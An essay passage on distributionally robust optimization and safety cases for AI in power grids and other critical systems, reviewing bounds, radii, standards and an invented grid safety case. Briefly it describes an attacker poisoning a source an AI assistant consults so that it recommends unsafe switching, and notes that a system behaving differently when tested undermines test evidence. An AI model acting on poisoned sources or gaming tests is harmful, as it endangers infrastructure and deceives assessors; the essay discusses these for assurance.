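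*Multiple Joint Chance Constraints Approximation for Uncertainty Modeling in Dispatch Problems* (2024) also varies the radius, while keeping the samples and the allowed risk fixed, and compares cost and reliability on new data. *Frequency Security-Aware Production Scheduling of Utility-Scale Off-Grid Renewable P2H Systems* (2026) schedules a hydrogen plant that runs on wind and solar power without a grid connection. The paper builds separate Wasserstein sets from past wind and solar forecast errors, and describes the radius as determining how conservative the schedule is.

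### A trained model at the centre of the set

*Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch* (2026) uses a trained model to generate scenarios of electricity demand. A second program uses these scenarios to work out the next day's dispatch. Because the scenarios inevitably contain forecasting errors, the paper puts a Wasserstein set around them.

The coverage formulas don't give a radius for this set, because the scenarios come from the trained generator and not from the true distribution of demand. Generating more scenarios would not correct an error in the generator. The radius has to cover that error too, which an operator can estimate only by comparing the scenarios with actual demand. Even with a suitable radius, the guarantee would apply to the cost or safety of the dispatch under uncertain demand, not to the accuracy of the trained model.

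### Cascading failures

In a cascading failure, a fault in one part of a system causes other parts to fail. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Mitigation of Risk of Cascading Failures* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2023) designs a controller for a system that has already partly failed. The controller minimizes the worst-case expected cost over a Wasserstein set and limits the CVaR of further failures. The paper takes the set's radius from the concentration formula for coverage, but gives no values for the formula's two unknown constants.

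They name power grids as an application, but their test uses six simulated self-driving vehicles that must form an evenly spaced line. Two of them start dangerously close together. Each vehicle's position is randomly disturbed at each of five time steps, which gives 30 uncertain numbers, and the data are 50 simulated trajectories. The formula is of little use in 30 dimensions. Even if both unknown constants were 1, the radius at 95 percent confidence would be about 0.91, nearly as large as the target gap of 1 between vehicles. Halving the radius would take about 54 billion trajectories.

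Liu and colleagues report no radius computed from the formula in their experiments. They try a range of radii and find that larger ones lead to fewer violations of the safety limits, as expected. Costs rise when the vehicles respond to commands with a longer delay or when the first two vehicles start closer together. If those two start too close, no sequence of commands satisfies the constraints, so the method finds no solution in the most dangerous situations.

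The data also come from normal conditions. Liu and colleagues collect the 50 trajectories from vehicles with no initial failure and no delay, and assume that the disturbances have the same distribution after a failure. On a power grid, losing a line changes the flows on the other lines and may also change the disturbances. The formula allows only for sampling error, so covering such a change would require a shift budget.

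The final optimization problem also probably contains an error. As printed, it uses the ambiguity set's confidence level where the standard CVaR formula uses the tail fraction. A developer who followed it at 95 percent confidence would limit the average over the worst 95 percent of cases, which is close to an ordinary average.

### A safety filter that takes the radius as given

A safety filter lets a high-performance controller run for as long as it is safe and then hands over to a more cautious backup. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, decide when to switch as follows:

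1. List the possible switching times, for example the next 50 time steps.
2. For each one, simulate 1,000 runs with disturbances drawn from a nominal distribution.
3. Measure how close each run comes to danger, and count it as a failure if its safety margin falls to $Lr$ or below. Here $r$ is the radius and $L$ is the most that the margin can change per unit of disturbance.
4. Compute the exact binomial upper limit on the failure probability, at a confidence level strict enough to allow for all 50 comparisons.
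5. Choose the latest switching time for which this limit is acceptable.

The ambiguity set uses the strict Wasserstein distance, so no disturbance may move by more than $r$. Each run's safety margin then changes by at most $Lr$, so a run whose margin stayed above $Lr$ remains safe. The required margin does not grow as the allowed failure probability shrinks, whereas in the power-flow test it grew from 0.5 to 25 units. But the assumption is much stronger, because a new kind of disturbance that moves farther than $r$ puts the true distribution outside the set even if it occurs only once in a million runs.

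The sampling part of the bound is easy to improve by running more simulations. With 50 switching times and 90 percent confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure give an upper limit of 0.6 percent, and about 6,200 would give 0.1 percent. However, more runs don't help establish the radius. Cherenson and colleagues assume the radius is known, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter when it isn't.

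The researchers tested the filter on three simulated systems. The first was a vehicle that had to pass two obstacles. It stayed safe in 24 of 25 runs, compared with 4 for an earlier version of the filter that ignored random disturbances and 7 for the best of the other methods. They had created the nominal distribution by moving each true disturbance by the length of the radius, which guaranteed that the radius was correct. The test therefore does not show what happens when the real shift is larger than assumed.

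The second system was a racing car. The researchers set the radius to 0.25 without deriving it and estimated from 100 recorded laps that $L$ was 2, so a simulated run counted as a failure if the car came within half a metre of the edge of the track. With realistic disturbances, the filter raised the number of safe half-laps from 38 to 46 out of 50 and reduced the average speed from 52.5 to 51.6 metres per second. With 46 successes in 50, the failure probability could still be as high as 17 percent at 95 percent confidence. The third system, a fighter jet flying through a canyon, stayed safe 88 percent of the time with the filter and 40 percent without it. The researchers designed the backup controllers for the car and the jet by hand and did not formally verify them.

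A larger radius made the first vehicle slower without clearly making it safer. Increasing the radius from 0.01 to 0.5 raised the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds and the number of safe runs from 23 to 24 out of 25. That one-run difference is no larger than chance variation, since the paper reports 22 safe runs in one place and 23 in another for the same settings. The guarantee applies to each switching decision separately, so the chance of a failure over a whole journey can be higher than the stated limit.

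### Recognizing unfamiliar nuclear accidents

*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) does certify a property of a trained AI model, though it uses conformal prediction and has no ambiguity set. The model diagnoses accidents in a nuclear power plant from sensor readings. A classifier trained on four kinds of accident will assign one of those four labels to any other kind, possibly with high confidence. The paper's method, SCOPE, is meant to reject such cases as unfamiliar.

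SCOPE trains a neural network to place short stretches of sensor data close together if they come from the same kind of accident. The score for a new stretch is its distance from the fifth-nearest training example, and the score for an accident run is the highest score of any stretch in it. SCOPE sets its rejection threshold by split conformal prediction on 142 calibration runs of familiar accidents. The readings within a run can depend on each other in any way, as with the trajectories of Pantazis and Chong, but here the runs only have to be exchangeable.

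All the data come from simulated accidents. The method was designed to reject no more than a stated fraction of familiar accidents. With a limit of 5 percent, it rejected 3.8 percent on average, and with a limit of 10 percent it rejected 6.2 percent.

The 1 percent target was too strict for the amount of data. The paper divides the target by a safety factor, which averaged 1.52, to allow for runs that are not fully exchangeable. At the resulting level, 142 calibration runs are too few for a finite threshold, so SCOPE accepted every run and caught no unfamiliar accidents. The paper gives 222 as the number of runs needed, but that figure is based on a safety factor of 2.22. With the reported factor of 1.52, about 151 would be enough. Without the factor, SCOPE rejected 1.0 percent of familiar accidents and caught 63 percent of unfamiliar ones.

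The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed accidents. Five kinds of accident that the model was not trained on had enough test runs for a meaningful result. SCOPE caught four of them almost every time, but it caught an average of only 8.8 percent of moderator dilutions, in which the reactor's power balance changes slowly. That average covers five versions of the model, each trained from a different random starting point, and the standard deviation was 19.7 percentage points. Because a detection rate can't be negative, a spread that large is possible only if one version caught about 44 percent of the dilutions and the others caught almost none.

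The detection rates for the other four kinds of accident may be optimistic, because the scoring rule was chosen after several were compared on the same unseen accidents. With one of the alternatives, SCOPE detected only about 13 percent of coolant letdown line breaks, one of the four kinds. The choice of rule does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, which holds for any scoring rule fixed before calibration.

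That guarantee may still fail in a real plant, where sensors drift, equipment ages and operators intervene. The paper recommends recalibrating regularly on recent, representative runs and using SCOPE alongside existing protection systems. But the four familiar accidents include losses of coolant and ruptured steam-generator tubes. No plant will have anything like 142 real examples of these, so the calibration will still depend on how well the simulator matches the plant.

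## Can such a bound carry a safety case?

Suppose that the operator of the invented power grid submits the screening model to an independent assessor. The evidence is a bound, computed either from an ambiguity set or from the 3,000 failure-free tests. The claim is that the grid is acceptably safe with the model in use. The argument from the evidence to the claim needs six premises:

1. The data represent the operating conditions for which the operator seeks approval.
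2. The ambiguity set contains the true operating distribution, or the bound holds without this.
3. The operator knows every constant in the radius.
4. The loss measures the harm.
5. The computer found the worst distribution in the set, or at least did not understate its loss.
6. The model's bound combines correctly with the evidence about the engineers, sensors and protective equipment around it.

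An assessor who is 95 percent sure of each of the six premises, and 95 percent sure of the bound if they all hold, has seven doubts of 5 percent each. These could total 35 percent, leaving 65 percent confidence in the conclusion. If the doubts are independent, the confidence is about 70 percent.

Doubt about whether the bound holds can also add more to the estimated chance of failure than the bound does. Suppose the assessor is 95 percent sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 but has no idea how high it might be otherwise. In the worst case, the chance that the next operating point produces a failure is 5.1 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the doubt.

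### The data and the operating conditions

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which it is approved. For conventional software, limits such as a temperature range may be enough to describe this domain. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a research report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the safety consultancy Adelard says that for AI the description must also include how often different inputs occur, because a model usually performs best on the cases that are most common in its data. A statistical bound requires the same information. If winter evenings are riskier than other times, a test set with too few of them underestimates the failure rate.

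An assessor could ask for a comparison of the test points with the operating log, by season, demand and lines out of service. Adelard's principles for judging data are relevance, integrity, and sufficiency and completeness. Splitting one archive at random into training and test data does not show that the data meet these principles, because any fault in the archive affects both sets. Suppose the archive is missing 1 hour in 1,000, always during disturbances that interrupt the measurements. If the model fails in all of those hours, they alone bring its failure rate to the operator's target of 1 in 1,000, and no test on the archive would reveal these failures.

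Good training data can be unsuitable for testing. Adelard suggests that the training data for a leak detector might contain more leaks than occur in practice, so that the model learns to recognize them. A failure rate measured on such a mixture is not the rate in operation. The operator can avoid this by drawing a separate test set at random from operating hours.

Another option is to narrow the domain until simple software can enforce it. For example, the model might run only when every line is in service and demand is below last year's peak, while engineers examine all other points. This makes the first premise easier to defend, but the model no longer helps in unusual conditions, when engineers may need it most. Adelard describes the same trade-off and advises against relying heavily on automatic detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because these detectors depend on the same incomplete data.

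### The operating distribution and the set

The operator should be able to divide the radius into sampling error and a shift budget, and to give a source for each. It also helps to calculate how much shift would defeat the claim. Suppose the operator claims an average loss below 0.10, the measured average is 0.05, and the one-dimensional radius for sampling error is 0.025. That leaves 0.025 for shift, which is half the measured average. Engineers can sensibly discuss whether next year's conditions might raise the average loss by that much.

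The claim about failures has almost no such margin. The 3,000 tests without a failure support a limit of 0.000998, only 0.000002 below the target. About one minute a year in a new state where the model always fails would use up that margin.

Past data cannot prove a limit on future change, and this applies to every safety argument based on testing or operating experience. A zero-failure bound on its own assumes that conditions do not change, a stronger assumption than any positive shift budget. An explicit budget gives the assessor a number to question, and the operator can set a date when the bound expires unless new tests are done.

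### The constants in the radius

An assessor could ask for a derivation that lists every constant and its source. The Wasserstein coverage formula would fail this test, because its constants depend on the unknown tail of the distribution. Formulas that use only the ranks of losses or the number of failures avoid the problem. Physical limits can also help. For example, a relay that disconnects a line at a set current caps the current, but the operator then needs evidence that the relay works.

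Some bounds also use $L$, the steepest rate at which the loss can change. Engineers can calculate a guaranteed limit on $L$ for a neural network by multiplying the limits for its layers, but the result is often very large. If each of ten layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, the limit for the whole network is 1,024. At a radius of 0.022, this adds 22.5 to the bound on a loss that never exceeds 1. Estimating $L$ from recorded data gives a smaller number, but it may be too small because the data may not include the steepest point.

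The number of data points needs the same scrutiny. If 3,000 consecutive hours contain only as much information as 300 independent ones, the zero-failure bound rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The assessor should therefore ask how the operator spaced the tests and how long disturbances on the grid usually last.

### The loss and the harm

A loss of 0.9 does not show how serious an error is until the operator connects it to damaged equipment or lost supply. Suitable evidence would include a hazard analysis that traces wrong answers to their consequences, and simulations of how the model's largest errors would affect the network. Screening has an advantage over many other uses of AI because engineers can calculate whether an operating point is secure. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list the lack of a stable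 correct answer among the reasons classical safety arguments are insufficient for AI.

The reference calculation can be wrong too. Suppose it marks 1 in 1,000 operating points as secure when they are not, and the model makes the same mistake each time. The test record shows no failures, but the operator has to add the reference calculation's error rate to the bound, which raises the limit on the true failure probability to about 1 in 500.

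The same wrong answer may also be harmless on a quiet night but start a blackout during a heatwave. Measuring the loss in megawatts of lost supply would reflect this, but such losses can have a long tail, which makes the bounds much weaker. It is simpler to count every missed insecure point as a failure, whatever its consequences.

That definition is cautious, but a useless model can satisfy it by flagging every point. The safety case therefore also needs a claim about false alarms. Adelard warns that operators may start to ignore a system that produces too many false alarms, and may then miss a genuine one.

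### The search for the worst case

This premise is weakest for neural networks with Wasserstein sets, because gradient ascent may miss the global maximum and so understate the worst case. Repeating the search from many starting points may expose the error but cannot prove that no higher value exists.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing a fixed list of stress tests with a generative model trained as an adversary, which could transform ordinary scenarios into those that do the most damage to a chosen decision. This may find hazards that engineers have not considered. But the loss it finds comes from one distribution in the ambiguity set, and the worst case over the set may be higher, so that loss cannot serve as the upper bound a safety claim needs.

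Neural network verification, which Dai and colleagues also recommend, can provide such a bound. A verifier tries to prove that no input within a given distance of a data point raises the loss above a stated level. This method suits the strict kind of Wasserstein set, in which no case moves farther than the radius. The verifier may run out of time on a large network, but the operator can count every unresolved point as a complete failure. If the verifier resolves 2,900 of 3,000 points, the other 100 add at most 0.033 to the average loss. An operator could accept that for a claim about the average, but four unresolved points are enough to rule out a claim of 1 in 1,000.

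In the essay *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems*, the author is unconvinced that strong assurances are possible for a system that was not designed for formal verification. A bound from fresh tests of the frozen model avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the model works internally or how well the search went.

### The rest of the system

*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how to justify the safety of advanced AI, recommends first assessing the harm that each subsystem could cause by itself, and then the harm that subsystems could cause by acting together. A robust bound contributes only to the first assessment, because it describes the model alone.

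*SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from a power grid. An attacker alters an information source that an AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a rushed operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays recovery. A bound on the assistant's error rate under normal inputs does not cover this sequence.

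In the screening example, human review provides less protection than it seems to, because engineers examine only the points the model flags and so miss any insecure point it clears. Adelard argues more generally that human supervision works only if the supervisor can recognize when to intervene and can then bring the system to a safe state.

The operator can test the next layer of protection directly by planting insecure points in a simulator, as if the model had cleared them, and recording whether the protective equipment prevents damage. If it does so for all of about 450 planted errors, this record and the model's own test record together give a limit of 1 in 100,000, at 95 percent confidence, on the probability that the model fails and the equipment does not prevent damage. This calculation divides the error allowance equally between the two records. Supporting the same limit by testing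 the model alone would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

The second record measures how the equipment performs when the model is wrong, so the calculation need not assume that the two layers fail independently. It does assume that the planted errors resemble the model's real errors, none of which the operator has seen yet. This assumption is easier to defend for relays that respond to measured current than for a second AI model trained on the same data, which may miss the same points.

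### The case for worst-case design

Dai and colleagues make a broad case for DRO in autonomous systems. They argue that average performance is a weak guide when rare events cause most of the harm, and that designers should search for those events before handing over control. They recommend six steps:

1. Define the mission loss and the conditions that the system must never violate.
2. Identify plausible kinds of shift.
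3. Choose the type of ambiguity set.
4. Set its size using historical periods of stress.
5. Tune the trade-off between caution and performance.
6. Link the robust bound to alarms or automatic responses in operation.

*Assured Autonomy* also recommends reporting ordinary and worst-case results together, so that managers and regulators can see how much the choice of ambiguity set matters. This would make the safety case easier to question. The protocol's fourth and fifth steps are its weak points, because the next shift may be larger than any in the records, and tuning the set's size means the stated confidence no longer holds. The paper is conceptual, so it does not test whether the protocol prevents failures.

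Power grids are its most persuasive example. Planners already check that the grid can survive the loss of any one major component (the N-1 rule). In N-1-1 studies, they allow corrective action after the first loss and then remove a second component. Dai and colleagues regard this as worst-case reasoning that is now standard practice, and they call for AI control that is "deterministic, certifiable, and constraint-preserving by construction". They suggest extending the approach with Wasserstein sets around records of weather and renewable generation.

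However, an N-1 study has no radius or probabilities. It checks a list of failures, so it is closer to ordinary robust optimization than to DRO. Any assessor can read the list, and for the loss of a particular line it is clearer than an ambiguity set. Ambiguity sets are more useful for errors that vary continuously, such as wind forecast errors.

The sixth step could protect the grid even if the shift budget is wrong, but alarms based on rare failures are slow. Suppose the failure rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and the alarm sounds after seven failures in 3,000 hours, or about four months. The alarm would detect the change in only 39 percent of four-month periods, and it would sound in 3 percent of them even if the rate had not changed. Engineers would also have to check the points that the model clears to see the failures. Dai and colleagues therefore include early signs, such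 as near misses and shrinking safety margins, among their signals.

### Doubts about safety cases for AI

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, questions whether established safety methods can be applied to advanced AI at all. Long explains that safety assurance begins with a boundary between the system and its environment. The designer overlooks some risks if the boundary is too narrow, and has to answer for risks that nobody on the project can control if it is too wide. The designer then argues that the system is safe in its operational design domain, usually under intended use and not under attack.

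Austin Long argues that applying this procedure to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. He says these are the problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of how intelligent agents work.

The objection has little force against the grid screening model, which has fixed inputs, one output and no means of acting by itself. It is stronger against an AI agent that can write code or use outside services, because the agent's boundary may change as it works. A statistical bound also assumes that the model responds to a test case as it would to an identical case in operation. If a system can recognize a test and behave differently, its test results may be poor evidence of its behaviour in operation, and a radius based on sampling error will not correct for this.

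The convention of assuming intended use is also a problem in infrastructure, where attacks are a central concern. An operator who follows it would leave the scenario described by Thapa and colleagues out of the safety case.

A bound applies only to the frozen version of a model that the operator tested, but Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on outside models that may change without notice. Adelard adds that even reordering the training data can significantly alter a model, so almost any change to the training process is likely to require complete revalidation.

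Some developers of advanced AI accept that the gap is large. In a September 2026 post quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* presents arguments on both sides. Writing a safety case makes researchers state their assumptions and think about failures that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur after deployment. But someone assigned to argue that a system is safe may start to reason towards that conclusion. An adjustable radius makes this easier, because a developer can reduce it until the claim passes. The developer should therefore fix the radius before seeing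 the results, or let the assessor choose it.

### What standards, law and regulators require

The four documents compared here express their assurance requirements as failure rates, general duties or criteria for the whole system. None of them requires a specific robustness radius.

The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. For each level, the allowed failure rate depends on whether the safety function has to act more than once a year.

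| Level | Probability of failure each time, if it acts at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

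The grid model screens one operating point an hour, so its limit is about 1 failure per 1,000 hours. This is 100 times too high for even the lowest level. The operator's stricter target of 1 in 100,000 would only reach the edge of that level.

The operator might argue that the model acts as a safety function only when an operating point is truly insecure, which may happen once a year. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would then lie on the boundary between levels 2 and 3. But 3,000 ordinary hours contain, on average, about a third of one such event, so a clean record over those hours provides almost no evidence about how the model handles insecure points. The operator would need to test the model on about 3,000 representative insecure points and find that it flags every one.

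The levels apply to a complete safety function, including its sensors and switches. For software, IEC 61508 also relies heavily on prescribed development methods. Adelard doubts that following such methods would bring the same benefit for most machine-learning models, because engineers cannot trace a requirement to the part of the model that fulfils it.

The usual safety case for a computer-based system in the UK nuclear industry has two parts, and the same difficulty affects both. The first part is evidence of excellent development. The second is independent checks of the finished system, and a statistical bound belongs there. Adelard concludes that AI components cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. One reason is that a model's answers to inputs between two tested ones are unpredictable, so no practical set of tests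 can cover all possible inputs.

This reason does not rule out a statistical bound. Random testing can put an upper bound on how often a model fails without showing that it answers every input correctly. But Adelard's other concerns still apply, including whether the tests represent operating conditions and whether people can check enough answers. The report's sections on data, testing and monitoring do not set a robustness radius, and none of its eleven recommended research topics is about choosing one.

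Adelard instead suggests three claims that could justify using AI:

- The rest of the system can tolerate any failure of the AI.
- Other components or people prevent its failures from causing harm.
- The AI reduces other risks by more than it adds, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

A bound is most useful for the third claim, because a comparison may not require an extremely low failure rate. For example, if the grid's present screening method misses 1 in 200 insecure points, a new model that misses fewer than 1 in 500 would be an improvement. Showing this would take about 1,500 insecure test points without a miss.

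The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, among other uses. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and they may achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans. Article 15 does not set a required failure rate or ambiguity-set radius, and it leaves methods of measurement to future benchmarks.

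A project funded by the French National Research Agency links DRO to the EU AI Act. A robust bound could form part of a developer's evidence, but Article 15 gives it no special status. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as energy supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

In their survey, Thapa and colleagues propose five assurance criteria for AI in critical infrastructure: the time from detecting a problem to containing it, explainability, robustness to attack, supply chain protection, and incident response. Robustness to attack is the closest to DRO, but none of the five is a distance between distributions. They also find that security research often assumes transparent models and offline tests, whereas infrastructure operators must run old equipment continuously and may not be able to inspect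 a supplier's model.

A regulator would struggle to set one radius for every system. Radii for KL and chi-square sets mean different things, and a Wasserstein radius depends on the units of measurement, so changing from megawatts to kilowatts multiplies it by 1,000. Regulators can compare systems more easily by their failure rates under named conditions, and leave each operator to justify the radius used to calculate those rates.

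### A safety case for the grid model

The table sets out the safety case for the grid model as claims, arguments and evidence, the format Lee and colleagues use. The numbers are invented, and each statistical claim has 95 percent confidence on its own.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 operating points under present conditions | A higher failure rate would probably have produced a failure in the tests | 3,000 independent, representative tests of the frozen model without a failure | The zero-failure bound |
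| Its average loss stays below 0.10 next year | The radius of 0.05 allows 0.025 for sampling error and 0.025 for shift | Measured losses, and changes in the average loss between past years | The robust bound, if the shift budget is large enough |
| The model runs only in approved conditions | Simple software sends all other operating points to engineers | Tests of that software and its operating log | Independent monitoring |
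| The model fails and damage follows on fewer than 1 in 100,000 operating points | Protective equipment prevents damage when the model is wrong | The model's test record, about 450 planted errors without damage, and an analysis of shared causes of failure | Independent protection, together with the zero-failure bound |
| The case remains valid after an update | The old results do not apply to a changed model | New tests before each update goes into service | Change control and a new bound |
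| The remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable | The model reduces risk overall, and further measures would cost far more than they are worth | A comparison with present screening, and a review of other measures | Engineering and regulatory judgement, informed by the bound |
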